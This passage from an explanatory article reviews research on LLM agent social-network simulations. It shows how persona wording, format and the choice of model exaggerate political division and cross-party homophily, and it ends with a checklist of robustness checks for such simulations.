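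The main results come from GPT-4o-mini, but the pattern was similar with three other models, including GPT-5.4-mini, and with a purely chronological feed. The extreme division on the platform therefore depends heavily on the personas. Some of Larooij and Törnberg's findings remain untested. The new experiment did not examine why a few users attract most of the followers, which could happen with any personas if popular accounts are easier to discover. Nobody has yet repeated all six changes to the platform with the shorter personas. If favouring empathetic posts produced many more cross-party ties with those personas, the pessimistic conclusion about architecture would be wrong.

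The love and hate statements came from each person's own answers, so they were among the most individual parts of the persona. Removing them corrected the average thermometer gap, but Michailidis and colleagues report averages for each party, which can't show whether any agent came closer to its source person. The agents may have become more realistic as a population but less like the people they were based on.

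### How much does interaction add?

The agents with full personas were already extremely partisan in the questionnaire, before they interacted, so interaction could hardly make them more partisan. The experiment therefore shows that exaggerated personas produce a divided network, but not how much interaction amplifies a small exaggeration.

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The persona always described a strategic player who wants to maximise points, but the researchers wrote it as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often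 with the bullet list than with the paragraph. Repetition probably contributes to the size of the gap, since one early defection gives the other player a reason to defect too.

The same format change made a difference of about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. Testing only DeepSeek would have suggested that the format doesn't matter.

Ye and colleagues also simulated a network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. Lengthening the feed from 5 to 10 posts raised the share of interactions between like-minded agents from 54% to 57%. Changing how many past events the agents could remember made no significant difference.

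### A position without its importance

The model may be treating every political statement as an instruction, as with the agents built from political tweets. Michailidis and colleagues connect this to salience (how prominent a subject is in someone's mind), because surveys ask everyone for a position on every question and often don't record how much they care. Marta may have given the Democrats an 8 in three seconds and seldom think about them otherwise, but her agent reads that she hates them even when it is deciding whether to follow someone who posts about tomatoes.

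Adding statements about soccer did not make the agents less partisan. Half the agents loved soccer and half hated it. As the researchers removed political statements, the agents became more divided over soccer, though not at every step. This fits the idea that the remaining statements gain weight when others are removed. But the division over soccer soon levelled off and stayed much smaller than the political division.

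Salience may not be the only reason for that difference. The agents share news headlines, and they probably have many more occasions to disagree about political news than about soccer. The model may also have learned from its training text that Americans choose who they spend time with by political party more than by sport.

A direct test would be to ask the source people how much each issue matters to them, then build agents with and without this information. It isn't obvious, though, how to tell an agent in a prompt that an issue matters little to it. Michailidis and colleagues cite evidence that even a sentence such as "You never talk about politics" can make the subject more prominent. Retrieval might work better, because the system could add Marta's opinion of the Democrats only when a post concerns politics. Michailidis and colleagues suggest interviews as another source, since people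 mostly bring up what matters to them, but they didn't test this.

### When party decides friendship

Political party can dominate an agent's choices even when the persona mentions it in just one word. In *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily* (homophily is the tendency to form ties with similar people), Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024) described 50 invented Americans by gender, age, race, religion and party. In the simplest of their more realistic methods, GPT-3.5 took the role of one person at a time and chose friends from a list of the others. Another method also showed the model the friendships formed so far.

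Cross-party friendships were 82% rarer with the first method and 66% rarer with the second than would be expected if people chose friends at random, given the group sizes. An earlier study of Twitter found they were 47% rarer, and even that figure may be too high for ordinary users because the study covered people who follow politicians. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, there were no cross-party friendships, and the network split in two.

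Shuffling the attributes so that party no longer correlated with race or religion didn't change this. When the model had to explain its choices, its explanations included politics for 86.7% of them and religion for 43%, though a model's explanation is not always the real reason for its choice. The model even seemed to underestimate homophily by race and religion.

These agents didn't post, argue or receive a feed, so the exaggeration was there from the start. They also had no list of things they loved and hated, so too many political statements in the persona can't be the whole explanation. The model also gives party more weight than the other attributes. Chang and colleagues suspect this comes partly from training text full of discussions about polarisation.

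Adding interests didn't help, because the model wrote them from the same five attributes. "Social justice" appeared among the interests of 62.5% of Democrats and 0.2% of Republicans. Even gardening was more common among Republicans (23%) than Democrats (16%). True details, such as Marta's tomatoes, might work better than invented ones, but the soccer test gives little reason to expect that.

### Why one matching number proves little

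No version of the persona matched all the benchmarks, so Michailidis and colleagues advise against removing statements until the share of cross-party ties matches the real one and then treating that persona as correct. Without the love and hate statements, the thermometer gap was right but cross-party ties were still almost absent. When more statements were removed and Democratic agents formed enough of these ties, the gap was too small. In the questionnaire, 46% of Democratic agents with the shortest personas were willing to follow a Republican, more than the 33% of liberal users who followed conservatives in the Twitter study from 2012.

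With four versions and several benchmarks, at least one version is likely to come close to a benchmark by chance. Two errors can also cancel out and produce a match. If the model overestimates how much party matters to everyone, hiding people's party may bring the total down to a realistic level. Such a simulation could still be wrong about a new feed.

The 21.5% is also a poor target for ordinary users. *The national network of US state legislators on Twitter* (Gopal, Kim and colleagues, 2024) measured it among 4,108 politicians in 2020. Only 6.4% of the follow ties connected legislators from different states, so most were between people who work in the same legislature and have professional reasons to watch the other party. The cross-party share also depends on the activity, at 23% for mentions but only 9.5% for retweets. On the simulated platform, an agent can follow someone only after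 reposting them, so its ties should arguably be compared with the 9.5%. By that standard, some of the shortened personas would form too many ties across party lines.

### The model behind the persona

Most simulations run all agents on the same model, so they can't separate the model's influence on who becomes popular from the persona's. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) separated the two by running a social network on up to four models at once. They rotated the models between runs, so that different models played the same persona.

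They measured how many comments an agent received per post, and how much of the variation between agents the model and the persona each explained:

| Models in the network | Explained by the model (%) | Explained by the persona (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 31.7 | 5.6 |

Agents running on gpt-oss-20b attracted the most comments in 94% of the runs that combined it with one or two other models. The same persona received 23% fewer comments when it ran on Magistral-Small than when it ran on gpt-oss-20b. The models' writing styles seem to be responsible. A classifier identified which of five models had written a text in 92% of cases, but identified which of 43 personas it belonged to in only 33%, which is still well above the roughly 2% expected from guessing.

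The rise from 10.2% to 31.7% probably overstates the effect of adding more models. Every network with four models contained both the most popular and the least popular one, while most pairs did not. The personas also came from agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and the experiment measured comments, not political ties. It therefore can't show whether the model or the persona influences political division more. But if a researcher ran Marta's agent on one model and Dale's on another, the difference in the models' styles alone could make one agent the more influential neighbour.

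### Checks for a simulation with personas

Michailidis and colleagues end with a checklist, and much of it also applies to agents that only answer questions. The most useful checks are:

- Publish the exact persona and the rule that produced each sentence, including cut-offs. Readers could then see that Marta's 8 became "hate".
- Report separately what the agent reads about itself and what others read about it.
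- Remove components one at a time as well as cumulatively, and repeat each version with different random seeds. In a cumulative test, the effect of the vote may depend on the party statement already being gone.
- Rewrite the persona in another format without changing its content, and run it on several models.
- Compare the outcome with several real findings, and report the ones it misses.
- Vary whatever the conclusion is about. A claim about platforms requires different platforms with the same personas, and it is more convincing if it holds for several kinds of persona.

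Ye and colleagues add that researchers should first state their claim and decide which changes ought to affect it. A different follower network may change the result for good reasons, which limits where the claim applies. Switching from a paragraph to a bullet list should not change the result, and if it does, the result depends on how the researchers implemented the simulation.

Tests that remove a component need similarly careful interpretation. If the county in the wind farm simulation stops splitting into two camps once the agents are no longer given their party, the split depended on that information. The split might still match the real county, because party may divide Marta's actual neighbours too, and only data about them can show whether it does.

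All of this takes time and money. A single run of Larooij and Törnberg's platform took several hours, and Michailidis and colleagues used only 200 agents with GPT-5.4-mini because of the cost. Ye and colleagues therefore ask for less testing of simulations that only suggest ideas, and the most testing of those meant as a basis for policy.
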